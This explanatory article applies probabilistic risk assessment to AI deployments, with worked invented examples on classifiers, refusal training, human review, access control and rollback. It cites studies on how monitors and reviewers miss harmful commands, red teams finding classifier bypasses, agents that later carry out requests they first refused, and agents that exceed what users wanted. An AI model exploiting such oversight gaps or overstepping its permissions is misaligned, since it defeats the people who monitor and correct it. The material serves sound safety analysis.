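# Probabilistic risk assessment for AI systems whose safeguards differ in kind and cannot replace one another

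## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and what makes AI safeguards hard to fit into it?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will have accidents and how much harm they will do. The analyst lists the pathways by which an initial event could lead to harm if safeguards fail, then estimates how often each pathway will occur and how much harm it will do. Nuclear engineers first used the method on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the aerospace and chemical industries later refined it.

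Probabilistic risk assessment has now reached AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for risk modeling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods.

### Three questions and an equation

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the field's standard definition of risk. It describes a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario, together with its probability and its damage, forms a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

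For a single pathway, the answers combine into the basic equation of the method:

expected harm per year = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the barriers fail × harm if they fail

The initiating event starts the pathway and creates the need for the safeguards to act. Analysts measure how often it occurs per year or per use. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. It is called a barrier once it is included in a risk model with a stated function and a probability of failure. A barrier's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when an initiating event requires it to act.

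The first two terms together give the frequency of the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome and multiplying the sum by the frequency of the initiating event, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (January 2024).

When a pathway has two barriers, the middle term is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, treats this rule as essential because it accounts for dependence between barriers. An analyst who multiplies two separately measured failure rates assumes that the barriers fail independently.

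Kaplan and Garrick accepted multiplying frequencies by failure probabilities but objected to then multiplying the result by harm. Suppose one accident kills one person every year and another kills ten thousand people once in ten thousand years. Both cause one expected death a year, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred to speak of "probability *and* consequence" and draw a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of exceeding it. Paté-Cornell adds that an average is little use to a decision maker who cares most about the extremes. The product of probability and harm is still in everyday use, and the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page gives it as the "traditional definition" of risk, next to the three questions.

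A risk assessment can also miss scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinite possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a row to the table, labelled "other", with its own probability. Analysts would estimate that probability from evidence, as they would any other, including the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet.

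### A tank that may overfill

In *Visualising Risk Reduction*, Chambers, McCulloch and Li (2024) give the example of a large petrol tank overfilling, with figures based on an earlier review by the UK Health and Safety Executive. One initiating event is the arrival of a parcel of fuel too large for the tank, which they estimate happens once a year. Two barriers can then prevent an overfill. The first is a high-level alarm that tells an operator to act, and the alarm and operator together fail 3 times in 10. The second is a separate automatic trip that closes off the tank, and it fails 1 time in 100. From this event, the tank therefore overfills 1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years.

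An event tree sets this out forwards in time. It starts from the oversized parcel and splits at each barrier into success and failure:

- The alarm works and the operator stops the transfer: 0.7 times a year.
- The alarm fails and the trip works: 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297 times a year.
- Both fail and the tank overfills: 0.003 times a year.

A fault tree runs in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes. It joins causes with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Each barrier named along the top of an event tree is the starting point of a fault tree, as the NRC's *Top event* entry explains. Suppose the alarm barrier fails if the level gauge misreads OR the operator does not respond, and the trip fails if its own sensor misreads OR its valve sticks. Given the oversized parcel, the tank overfills if the alarm barrier fails AND the trip fails.

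An analyst can use a fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, which the NRC's glossary describes as the smallest combinations of failures needed to cause the outcome. This tree has four: gauge and sensor, gauge and valve, operator and sensor, and operator and valve. Failures of the gauge, operator and valve together would also overfill the tank, but that set is not minimal because a misreading gauge and a stuck valve would be enough even if the operator responded perfectly.

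The main use of minimal cut sets is to find the short ones. If the alarm and the trip took their reading from the same gauge, the gauge alone would be a cut set, and the figure of 0.003 would be too low. This is a simple case of common-cause failure. *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis*, a case study of a butane tank, makes this argument against layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a quicker barrier-by-barrier calculation common in the chemical industry. LOPA assumes that the barriers are independent, whereas a fault tree can include the equipment they share.

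A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of losing control. The knot in the middle is the moment control is lost, here the overfill. Initiating events are on the left, and the lines from them to the knot cross the barriers that might prevent the overfill. Outcomes such as a pool fire, an explosion or a spill without ignition are on the right, and the lines to them cross the barriers that might limit them. For the pool fire, Chambers and colleagues multiply the 0.003 by a 0.1 chance of immediate ignition and then by the failure probabilities of four more barriers: 0.1 for the containment walls, 0.1 for keeping people away from the tanks, and 0.8 each for emergency response and firefighting. The result is about two pool fires per million years of operation from this cause.

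In the table, the alarm fails 3 times in 10 when the parcel is too large but 5 times in 10 when somebody fills the wrong tank, so its failure probability depends on what went wrong. The table also includes a check that staff have set up the route to the correct tank. This check fails 3 times in 10 against the wrong-tank error, but its failure probability against an oversized parcel is 1, because even a perfect check of the route does nothing about the size of the delivery.

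### The safeguards of an AI deployment

A company might offer the public an AI assistant that can act as an agent, running commands and editing files for its users. The company's safeguards would do several different jobs.

- Some make initiating events rarer. User verification establishes who a customer is, and access limits restrict who may use which capabilities and how much. Both reduce the number of dangerous requests that ever reach the model.
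- Some stop a sequence that has begun. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. A rule-based check is ordinary code, for instance a list of commands that the agent may not run.
- Some detect and respond. Monitoring software searches the records of use for suspicious patterns, and human reviewers look at what it finds and can suspend an account.
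- Some limit the harm. Restricted permissions confine an agent to certain files or tools, and rollback restores an earlier state after the agent has done damage.
- Some govern the rest. Policies lay down which safeguards must be in place, and audits check whether they are.

Developers do not necessarily divide safeguards this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that Google DeepMind's framework at the time separated security controls, which guard against theft of the model, from deployment controls, which begin with safety training and filters. They saw OpenAI's training and guardrails as a hierarchy of controls of the kind that engineers already draw in bow-tie diagrams.

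At first sight, the functions seem to map neatly onto the equation. The first group lowers the frequency of initiating events, the second lowers the probability that the barriers fail, and the fourth lowers the harm. Detection can lower either the probability of barrier failure or the harm, depending on when it happens. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes approval checkpoints in the software that turns an agent's outputs into actions. A person at such a checkpoint can prevent a deletion by refusing to approve it, while someone who reads about it the next morning can only limit the damage. A list of safeguards might call both "human review".

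Governance is harder to fit in because it has no term of its own in the equation. An audit can't stop a tank from overfilling, but it may be the reason the trip still fails only once in a hundred demands. Bow-tie diagrams can represent this kind of support. Chambers and colleagues call a condition that weakens a barrier a "degradation factor" and attach further controls to that factor. But an audit may protect many barriers at once, in which case its value is spread across several of the model's numbers, with no separate number for the audit.

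The tank's trip is separate from the fuel, and an engineer can take it apart into a sensor and a valve with known failure rates. Refusal training is harder to assess because it changes the same model that would produce the dangerous answer, and it has no parts of that kind. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to developers fitting the internal structure of these models to data, which leaves them without a complete blueprint of the internal logic. A fault tree for a valve is credible because it traces failures down to components. A fault tree for "the model fails to refuse" can so far only list observed ways of getting round the refusal.

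The list of scenarios is also less reliable. PRA depends on analysts identifying most failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row would have to account for far more of the total than it does for a tank, and analysts would have a much shorter record from which to estimate it. For some pathways, there may also be no barrier that the company could install. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between different organisations' agents and are beyond the control of any single organisation.

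The available measurements don't fill the gap either. Touzet and colleagues report that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do, and insist that such scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A high score on a test of hacking skill provides some information about the hazard, but not the number of attempted attacks per year or the share that the safeguards would stop.

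### Unlike safeguards and irreplaceable ones

Safeguards are heterogeneous if they work by different mechanisms. They are redundant if each alone could stop the same pathway, so that harm requires all of them to fail, and non-redundant if they cannot replace one another, so that the failure of one is enough to open a pathway. The first property concerns how safeguards work and the second concerns what they can stand in for. All four combinations occur in AI deployments:

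| | Redundant | Non-redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Two classifiers that both screen answers for instructions on making explosives | One classifier that screens for explosives instructions and another that screens for customers' personal data |
| Heterogeneous | Refusal training and a classifier, both directed at explosives instructions | A classifier for explosives instructions and a permission limit that keeps an agent from deleting a company's records |

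People easily confuse redundancy with diversity because safety engineers recommend them together. The NRC's glossary gives "redundancy and diversity" as one of several definitions of defence in depth, the principle of never relying on a single layer. Engineers want diversity so that backups do not all fail for the same reason, which assumes that the safeguards are backups for one another. A developer's list of five different kinds of safeguard may describe five defences against one harm or one defence against each of five harms, and the list alone does not show which.

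Whether two safeguards are redundant also depends on the pathway to harm. Refusal training and the explosives classifier back each other up when a user asks for a bomb recipe. If the user asks for a letter to defraud pensioners, the classifier doesn't help, leaving only refusal training to stop the request.

One level of Google DeepMind's deployment controls called for keeping the number of incidents below a prescribed level. McDermid and colleagues observe that for the gravest harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest a charitable reading in which an "incident" means that a request has triggered a mitigation. A target above zero could then be acceptable, because several mitigations would have to fail before anyone came to harm. They state that this assumes multiple mitigations for the more severe outcomes. The reasoning therefore doesn't apply to a pathway with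 only one effective safeguard, however many other safeguards the company runs.

Can a calculation designed for tanks and reactors represent safeguards that differ this much in kind and often cannot replace one another? What would the number assigned to each safeguard mean? When would such safeguards fail together? If a developer puts all of them into one framework, what might a regulator, auditor or company board wrongly conclude from the result?

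## How does the calculation change when one safeguard cannot replace another?

An analyst can multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards only if the safeguards are redundant, like the petrol tank's alarm and automatic trip. If they protect against different events, multiplying makes the system look much safer than it is.

### Multiply along a pathway, add across pathways

Take a single pathway whose initiating event occurs f times a year, with n barriers that could each stop it alone. If the first barrier fails with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, then:

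harmful events per year = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

As before, each probability after the first assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. With several pathways, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results:

total harmful events per year = (f × p₁ × p₂ × …) for pathway A + (f × p₁ × p₂ × …) for pathway B + …

In a fault tree, an AND gate combines each initiating event with the failures of all the barriers on its pathway, and an OR gate combines the pathways.

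Reliability engineers call these arrangements parallel and series. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, and a series system fails if any component does. If the components fail independently, the formulas for a single occasion are:

parallel: probability of system failure = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

series: probability of system failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If two components fail independently, each 1 time in 100, a parallel system, which needs only one of them to work, fails 1 time in 10,000. A series system, which needs both, fails almost 2 times in 100, because the combined failure probability is close to the sum of the individual ones when they are small.

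In engineering terms, an AI assistant's refusal training and output classifier are in parallel, because the classifier can still block the answer to a dangerous request after refusal training has failed. The term can confuse people because the two safeguards act one after the other, which sounds like a series.

Frequencies are easier to add than probabilities because they can exceed 1, as in twenty harmful events a year. Adding the pathways' average frequencies gives the correct total even if the pathways are connected, provided that each pathway's own figures are right. For example, a faulty software update that weakens barriers on two pathways at once makes harmful events cluster, so the company has more very bad years and more very good ones, but the average stays the same.

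### An invented deployment

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant with four safeguards against three kinds of event. All the figures here are invented.

- Users make 1,000 harmful requests a year. Refusal training fails to stop 5 in 100, and a classifier fails to stop 2 in 100 of those that get past it.
- The assistant, working as an agent, makes 200 destructive errors a year, such as trying to delete a customer's files. A rule-based check on its commands misses 1 in 10.
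- Outsiders make 2 attempts a year to steal the model. Access control, which restricts who can reach the files that make up the model, fails 1 time in 100.

A coverage table shows which safeguards act on which initiating events. A safeguard that does nothing against an event gets a failure probability of 1 in that event's row, as the tank's route check does for an oversized parcel.

| Initiating event | Times a year | Refusal training | Classifier | Rule-based check | Access control | Harmful events a year |
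|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Destructive agent error | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| Attempt to steal the model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Following the coverage table gives 1 + 20 + 0.02 = 21.02 harmful events a year. Someone who saw only a list of the four safeguards might instead multiply all four failure probabilities and get one in a million. Applied to all 1,202 initiating events, that gives about 0.0012 harmful events a year, or one in roughly 830 years, which is too low by a factor of about 17,500. This calculation wrongly replaces the 1s in each row of the table with figures from other rows, so it counts a rule against deleting files as a defence against thieves.

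The error also grows as more safeguards are added. If the company adds a filter that catches 9 in 10 leaks of customers' personal data, the mistaken figure falls tenfold, to one harmful event in about 8,300 years. The correct total for these three pathways stays at 21.02, because the filter acts on none of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula for extreme risks would obscure important differences between mechanisms. Blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from the pathway that needs it, but they say analysts should examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses before making any claim about the total risk.

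### From counting events to counting losses

The figure of 21.02 is a sum that includes a harmful answer, a deleted file and a stolen model. Process engineers avoid adding such different things directly. The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), a standard for safety systems in the process industries, recommends adding up fires separately from toxic releases, then converting each sum into a risk of death and totaling those risks.

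The invented company can use money as its common unit. Suppose a harmful answer costs $10,000, a destructive error costs $1,000 and a theft of the model costs $50 million. The expected annual loss is then $10,000 from harmful requests, $20,000 from agent errors and $1 million from theft, or $1.03 million in total.

This reverses the ranking. Agent errors make up 95% of the harmful events but only 2% of the expected loss, while theft makes up 0.1% of the events and 97% of the loss. A successful theft happens on average once in 50 years, so in a typical year the company would lose about $30,000 and record no theft. A manager who judged the safeguards by the incident log would spend the budget on the rule-based check.

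### Which safeguard matters most?

Analysts use importance measures to work out how much each barrier matters to the total risk. Two common ones are:

- risk reduction worth, which is the current risk divided by the risk if the barrier never failed;
- risk achievement worth, which is the risk if the barrier always failed divided by the current risk.

For the invented company's access control, the first ratio is $1.03 million divided by $30,000, or about 34. The second is about 97, because both theft attempts would succeed each year without access control. For the classifier, the ratios are about 1.01 and 1.5.

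The same information is easier to read in dollars:

| Safeguard | Share of harmful events on its pathway | Cut in expected loss if its failure rate halves | Expected loss a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 4.8% | 0.5% | $1.22 million |
| Classifier | 4.8% | 0.5% | $1.52 million |
| Rule-based check | 95.1% | 1.0% | $1.21 million |
| Access control | 0.1% | 48.5% | $100.03 million |

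Halving the classifier's failure rate would save this company $5,000 a year, while halving the failure rate of access control would save $500,000. A developer could therefore report steady progress on its classifiers while its total risk barely fell.

The company still needs the classifier, because removing it would raise the expected loss by almost half. Analysts calculate both the benefit of improving a barrier and the harm from removing it, because the first can be small even when the second is large.

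These measures also change one barrier at a time, so they understate the importance of barriers that back each other up. Removing refusal training alone would add $190,000 to the expected loss, and removing the classifier alone would add $490,000. Removing both would add almost $10 million, because all 1,000 harmful requests would succeed. But the rule-based check and access control are on separate pathways, so removing both increases the expected loss by exactly the sum of the increases from removing each alone.

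The ranking depends most on access control's failure rate, which is also the hardest figure to check. With two attempts a year and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the company would wait 50 years on average to see access control fail once. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the total expected loss is $130,000 a year. If it is 1 in 10, the total is $10.03 million. No plausible error in the classifier's failure rate would change the total nearly as much.

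### Detection and response make one barrier

Suppose the company now adds monitoring to the theft pathway. If a thief gets past access control, software detects the theft in 90% of cases, and staff cut the connection in time in 80% of those. Monitoring therefore stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of these thefts, so the barrier fails 28% of the time.

Detection and response are in series. The barrier fails if either one does, because staff can't stop a theft that nobody has detected. With failure rates of 0.1 for detection and 0.2 for response, the barrier works 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and fails 28% of the time, which reduces the expected loss from theft from $1 million to $280,000 a year. An analyst who listed detection and response as separate barriers would instead multiply their failure rates, conclude that the pair fails only 2% of the time, and put the expected loss at $20,000.

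*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the final report of the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, sets minimum requirements for an effective protection layer, its term for a barrier. The layer must be able to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act effectively and in time. If it lacks any of these abilities, the analyst should treat what remains as an improvement to another layer. A high-level alarm alone is therefore not a complete layer, even if its sensor is separate from the gauge that operators use to control filling. By the same reasoning, monitoring software should not count as a barrier if nobody reads its alerts.

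Splitting a barrier into steps also helps the company decide what to fix. With perfect detection, the invented barrier would still fail 20% of the time, because the staff would respond too late to one theft in five. Perfect response would reduce the failure rate to 10%. The 80% chance of responding in time depends on the speed of the attack. If a thief can copy the model in an hour and reviewers look at alerts the next morning, better detection software will make almost no difference.

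### What must a safeguard do to earn credit?

The calculation so far assumes that each safeguard belongs in the table. LOPA, the chemical industry's barrier-by-barrier method, has explicit tests for whether a safeguard should be counted. Companies developed it in the 1990s, partly to settle arguments about how many layers of protection a plant needed. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a guide from the American chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), "the loudness or persistence of an individual" occasionally decided these arguments.

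Under the guidance in *BS IEC 61511-3*, a layer counts as an independent protection layer if it passes four tests:

- It is specific. Its sole purpose is to prevent or limit one hazardous event, although that event may have several causes.
- It is independent of the other layers that protect against the same danger.
- It is dependable. People can count on it to do its job, and its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures.
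- It is auditable, which means that people can regularly test whether it still works.

The layer must also be available at least 90% of the time and reduce the risk by a large amount. The minimum reduction rose from tenfold in a November 2000 draft, which *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces, to a hundredfold in the published standard. All four of the invented company's safeguards would meet the draft's minimum, but only access control would meet the published one.

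Under the standard, the analyst still multiplies by the failure probability of a layer that fails the tests, but cannot classify it as an independent protection layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group's version of LOPA was stricter. Every layer had to be effective, independent and auditable to get any credit, and it also had to be independent of the initiating event.

A worked example in the standard shows why that last condition matters. Pressure in a chemical reactor can rise because the cooling water fails or because the loop that controls the steam supply fails, and each is assumed to happen once in ten years. If the cooling water fails, the control system can shut off the steam, and the analyst gives it a failure probability of 0.1. If the steam control loop fails, that layer is unavailable, but the other layers stay the same. The resulting frequencies are one in a billion per year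 for the first cause and one in a hundred million for the second, so the pathway with the missing layer contributes more than 90% of the total.

(Nobody could check a claim about a billion years of operation. The example reaches it by multiplying seven modest-looking numbers, none smaller than 0.01.)

If two layers share a component such as a sensor or an operator, the simplest form of LOPA treats them as one. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process safety consultancy, suggests crediting only one of them, either the layer with the higher failure probability, which is the cautious choice, or the layer that acts first. Such sharing is easy to miss. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent but may rely on the same electricity, compressed air or cooling water. *Overfill of vapour recovery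 units* (2023), a bulletin from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection depended on its ordinary control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed too, and petrol escaped.

People can apply good tests badly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven LOPA studies of petrol tanks, which are a much more familiar technology than AI agents. Some studies handled the dependence between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently. Some divided an initiating event into several smaller errors and assumed that these were independent, which may have made the event look unrealistically rare. Most had no sensitivity study, which checks how the answer changes when an input changes, and the one described in the review varied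 only one input.

### The tests applied to three AI safeguards

Refusal training does poorly on specificity because developers use it against many hazards, from bomb recipes to fraudulent letters, rather than a single hazardous event. Primatech describes a looser version of the test, which requires only that the layer's purpose be to prevent or limit a hazard, and refusal training would pass it. The stricter version is still useful because it leads the analyst to ask for a separate failure probability for each kind of request.

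Whether refusal training is independent depends on the pathway. When a user makes a harmful request, the initiating event comes from outside the model, so refusal training can be independent of that event, though it may still not be independent of the classifier. When the model makes a destructive error while working as an agent, the same model would have to notice the error and refuse to continue. The Process Safety Leadership Group rules out the equivalent arrangement on a fuel tank. If a faulty gauge caused the overfill, the analyst can't take credit for an alarm that uses the same gauge.

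An auditor can test refusal training by running a fixed set of harmful prompts on each new version of the model, but a good result on one version does not show that the next will do well. Primatech includes "management of change" among the core attributes that CCPS proposes for a protection layer, which means formally reviewing every modification before making it. Retraining a model to write better code counts as a modification to its refusal training, even if the developer does not see it that way.

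The rule-based check does better. Its job is specific, and its code is separate from the model, so a mistake in the model's reasoning won't necessarily affect it. An auditor can test it by sending it every forbidden command and seeing whether it blocks them.

A check against a list of forbidden commands is not fully dependable, because an agent may delete files through a script or tool that is not on the list. The check also needs what CCPS calls access security, or protection against unintended or unauthorised changes. If the agent has permission to edit the list, the check is no longer independent of the agent.

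Human review of suspicious accounts can be specific if the reviewers have a defined task, such as finding and suspending people who seek help with explosives. Whether the review is independent depends on how cases reach the reviewers. If they see only the requests the classifier flags, they can't catch the ones it misses. The analyst should then treat the classifier and the reviewers as parts of one barrier, as with detection and response. Reviewers who also read a random sample of other conversations have some independent chance of finding a problem. That chance may be small, and the Process Safety Leadership Group would give no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks.

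People are much less reliable under stress. *BS IEC 61511-3* gives typical failure probabilities of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a trained person who is not under stress, and between 1 in 2 and certain failure for a person who is. These figures come from process plants, so an AI company should not simply copy them, but they give it good reason to doubt a review process that it has measured only at quiet times. The company could slip realistic test cases into the queue at busy times and record how many the reviewers catch and how long they take to suspend the account.

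## What does a failure probability mean for each kind of safeguard?

The invented company had a failure probability for each of its four safeguards. A real company starts with evidence in different units, such as missed requests, refused prompts, hours of an attacker's time and dollars of unrepaired damage. An analyst has to convert this evidence into probabilities before using it in the risk equation, and each conversion adds an assumption.

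| Safeguard | Term it changes | Usual form of the evidence | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Probability that the barrier fails | Share of dangerous requests missed | Real requests resemble the test requests |
| Refusal training | Probability that the barrier fails | Share of harmful prompts refused | Every answer that is not a refusal does harm, and refusals last |
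| Human review | Probability that the barrier fails, or harm if the review comes afterwards | Share of planted cases caught | Reviewers are as busy and as alert as they were in the test |
| Access control | Frequency of the initiating event, or probability that the barrier fails | Time or money needed to get past it | How many attackers would spend that much |
| Rollback | Harm | Damage and cost that remain after restoration | The test damage resembles real damage |
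| Policies and audits | None directly | Records of compliance | How often other barriers would fail without them |

### Classifiers and refusal training

A developer can estimate a classifier's failure probability by counting the dangerous requests it misses, but the result depends heavily on which requests are in the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks commands on the user's behalf in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

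The miss rate also depends on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate. The first stage of this classifier alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. Adding a second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

Some dangerous actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, so a harmful edit there gets through without counting as a miss. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside test, reports an 81% miss rate over 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and says many risky changes got through this way. The figure needs checking against the original study, but the gap follows from auto mode's design.

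The analyst must also decide what counts as one event. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful requests. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 harmful requests gets at least one past the classifier with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The failure probability is therefore 0.02 if an event is one request, and 0.64 if it is one person making 50 requests.

For refusal training, subtracting the refusal rate from 1 can give a very poor estimate of the failure probability. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an agent called DrugAgent refused 8.7% of harmful requests on average, which would suggest a failure probability of 0.913, but only 1.3% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the responses were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. If that was because the agent did the tasks badly, a more capable agent with the same refusal rate could be more dangerous.

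A model that refuses a dangerous request may still carry it out later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often this happened in long interactions with agents. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of the adversarial runs, but later carried out the request in 8% of those. Mistral Large 3 did so after 60% of its initial refusals. A test that stopped after the first answer would have counted all of these refusals as successes for the safeguard.

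### Human review depends on the workload

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers rejected it, which gives a failure probability of 0.86. The process industry's typical figure for a trained person who is not under stress is 0.01 or lower.

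The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, so it missed 11%. Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default in its product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose by approving, and people protecting their own files might do better.

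The figure for human review changes again if people review only the commands that the classifier has let through. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. An analyst who puts human review after the classifier in an event tree should therefore start from a failure probability of about 0.95, although six catches are too few for a precise estimate.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret than planted cases. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects. This fits the study's explanation that reviewers had become less careful, but the agents may instead have been writing better code.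 Nobody established which approved changes were faulty, so the miss rate is unknown.

Asking human reviewers how often they miss defects would not establish their failure probability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more cases can make a system less safe if they get worse as the queue grows. As an invented example, suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. A selective filter sends reviewers 50 actions a day, including six of the dangerous ones, and they catch 80% of those six, or 4.8 a day. A cautious filter sends 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, but the tired reviewers catch only 30% of the ten, or 3 a day. No single failure probability for human review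 would be right for both filters.

A reviewer's failure rate also depends on the time available for each case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted errors and varied how many facts it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment didn't measure how well people would do, but it shows that a reviewer's failure rate can mean very little unless we also know how much checking the reviewer could do.

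### From hours of effort to a probability

Security testers often report how long it took them to break a safeguard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn this into an estimate of risk. A red team, which is a group paid to attack the system, records how many harmful requests it gets answered and how much time it spends evading the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the time an attacker would have needed with an unprotected model. Then:

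expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The failure probability is an average over attackers with different amounts of patience. Suppose an attack takes four weeks with an unprotected model and the safeguards add six more. If 30% of would-be attackers would work for four weeks but only 6% would work for ten, the safeguards stop four in five attacks that would otherwise succeed, so their failure probability is 6/30, or 0.2. If 15% would work for ten weeks, it is 0.5. The red team's result is the same in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because of a guess about how long attackers would keep working.

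The method also assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that the attempts are independent, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative.

The developer measures the effect of account bans separately. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts have to estimate how much faster illegal methods would be, since testers can't use them.

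Whether this effort changes the first or second term of the equation depends on where the pathway begins. If the initiating event is "someone wants to misuse the model", people who give up count as barrier successes. If it is "someone makes a serious attempt", the access controls reduce its frequency by deterring people from starting. Either starting point is acceptable, but an analyst who counts the same discouraged attackers in both terms counts the safeguard's effect twice.

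### One classifier system in three units

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red team looked for one method that would get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, it found one such method, which took 30 hours to discover. In a separate test on a fixed set of recorded attacks, one component of the system let through about 1.4% of them.

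An analyst who needs a failure probability could therefore pick 1 in 198,000, pick 1.4%, or try to derive one from 30 hours. The first two differ by a factor of almost 3,000. Many of the 198,000 attempts were presumably experiments on the way to a working attack, so the first figure describes how rarely a tester found a general method. It is no longer relevant once someone publishes the method and other people use it.

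Hours and attempts can also rank systems differently. An earlier two-stage version had almost the same number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as the single classifier before it, but the red team took less time on average to find them. (The bounty rules had changed in between, so this comparison is loose as well.)

The 86% failure rate for human review and the classifiers' figure of 1 in 198,000 come from tests too different to compare. Each human reviewer saw one obviously dangerous command, while the red team spent weeks trying to break the classifiers. The ratio of the two rates, about 170,000, therefore doesn't measure how much better classifiers are. Comparing human review with auto mode is much fairer because both judged the same 1,053 commands. But that comparison covers only obvious dangers, and auto mode did worse on the 52 real cases, where the agent's actions looked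 more reasonable.

### Rollback and policies

Rollback does not prevent an accident, so it belongs in the harm term. The invented company's agent makes 20 destructive errors a year that get past the rule-based check, each costing $1,000. If rollback repairs 95% of them at $50 each and fails on the rest, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $1,950 a year, but there are still 20 errors. If the analyst instead entered rollback as a barrier with a failure probability of 0.05, the model would show one error a year and a loss of $1,000.

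A successful restoration can still leave damage elsewhere. An agent that has deleted a file may also have emailed a customer about it, and restoring the file doesn't recall the email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring these unrecovered effects and the harm they cause. Some losses cannot be reversed at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of leaked information, which nobody can make secret again. The company should therefore not count rollback as a safeguard against theft of the model.

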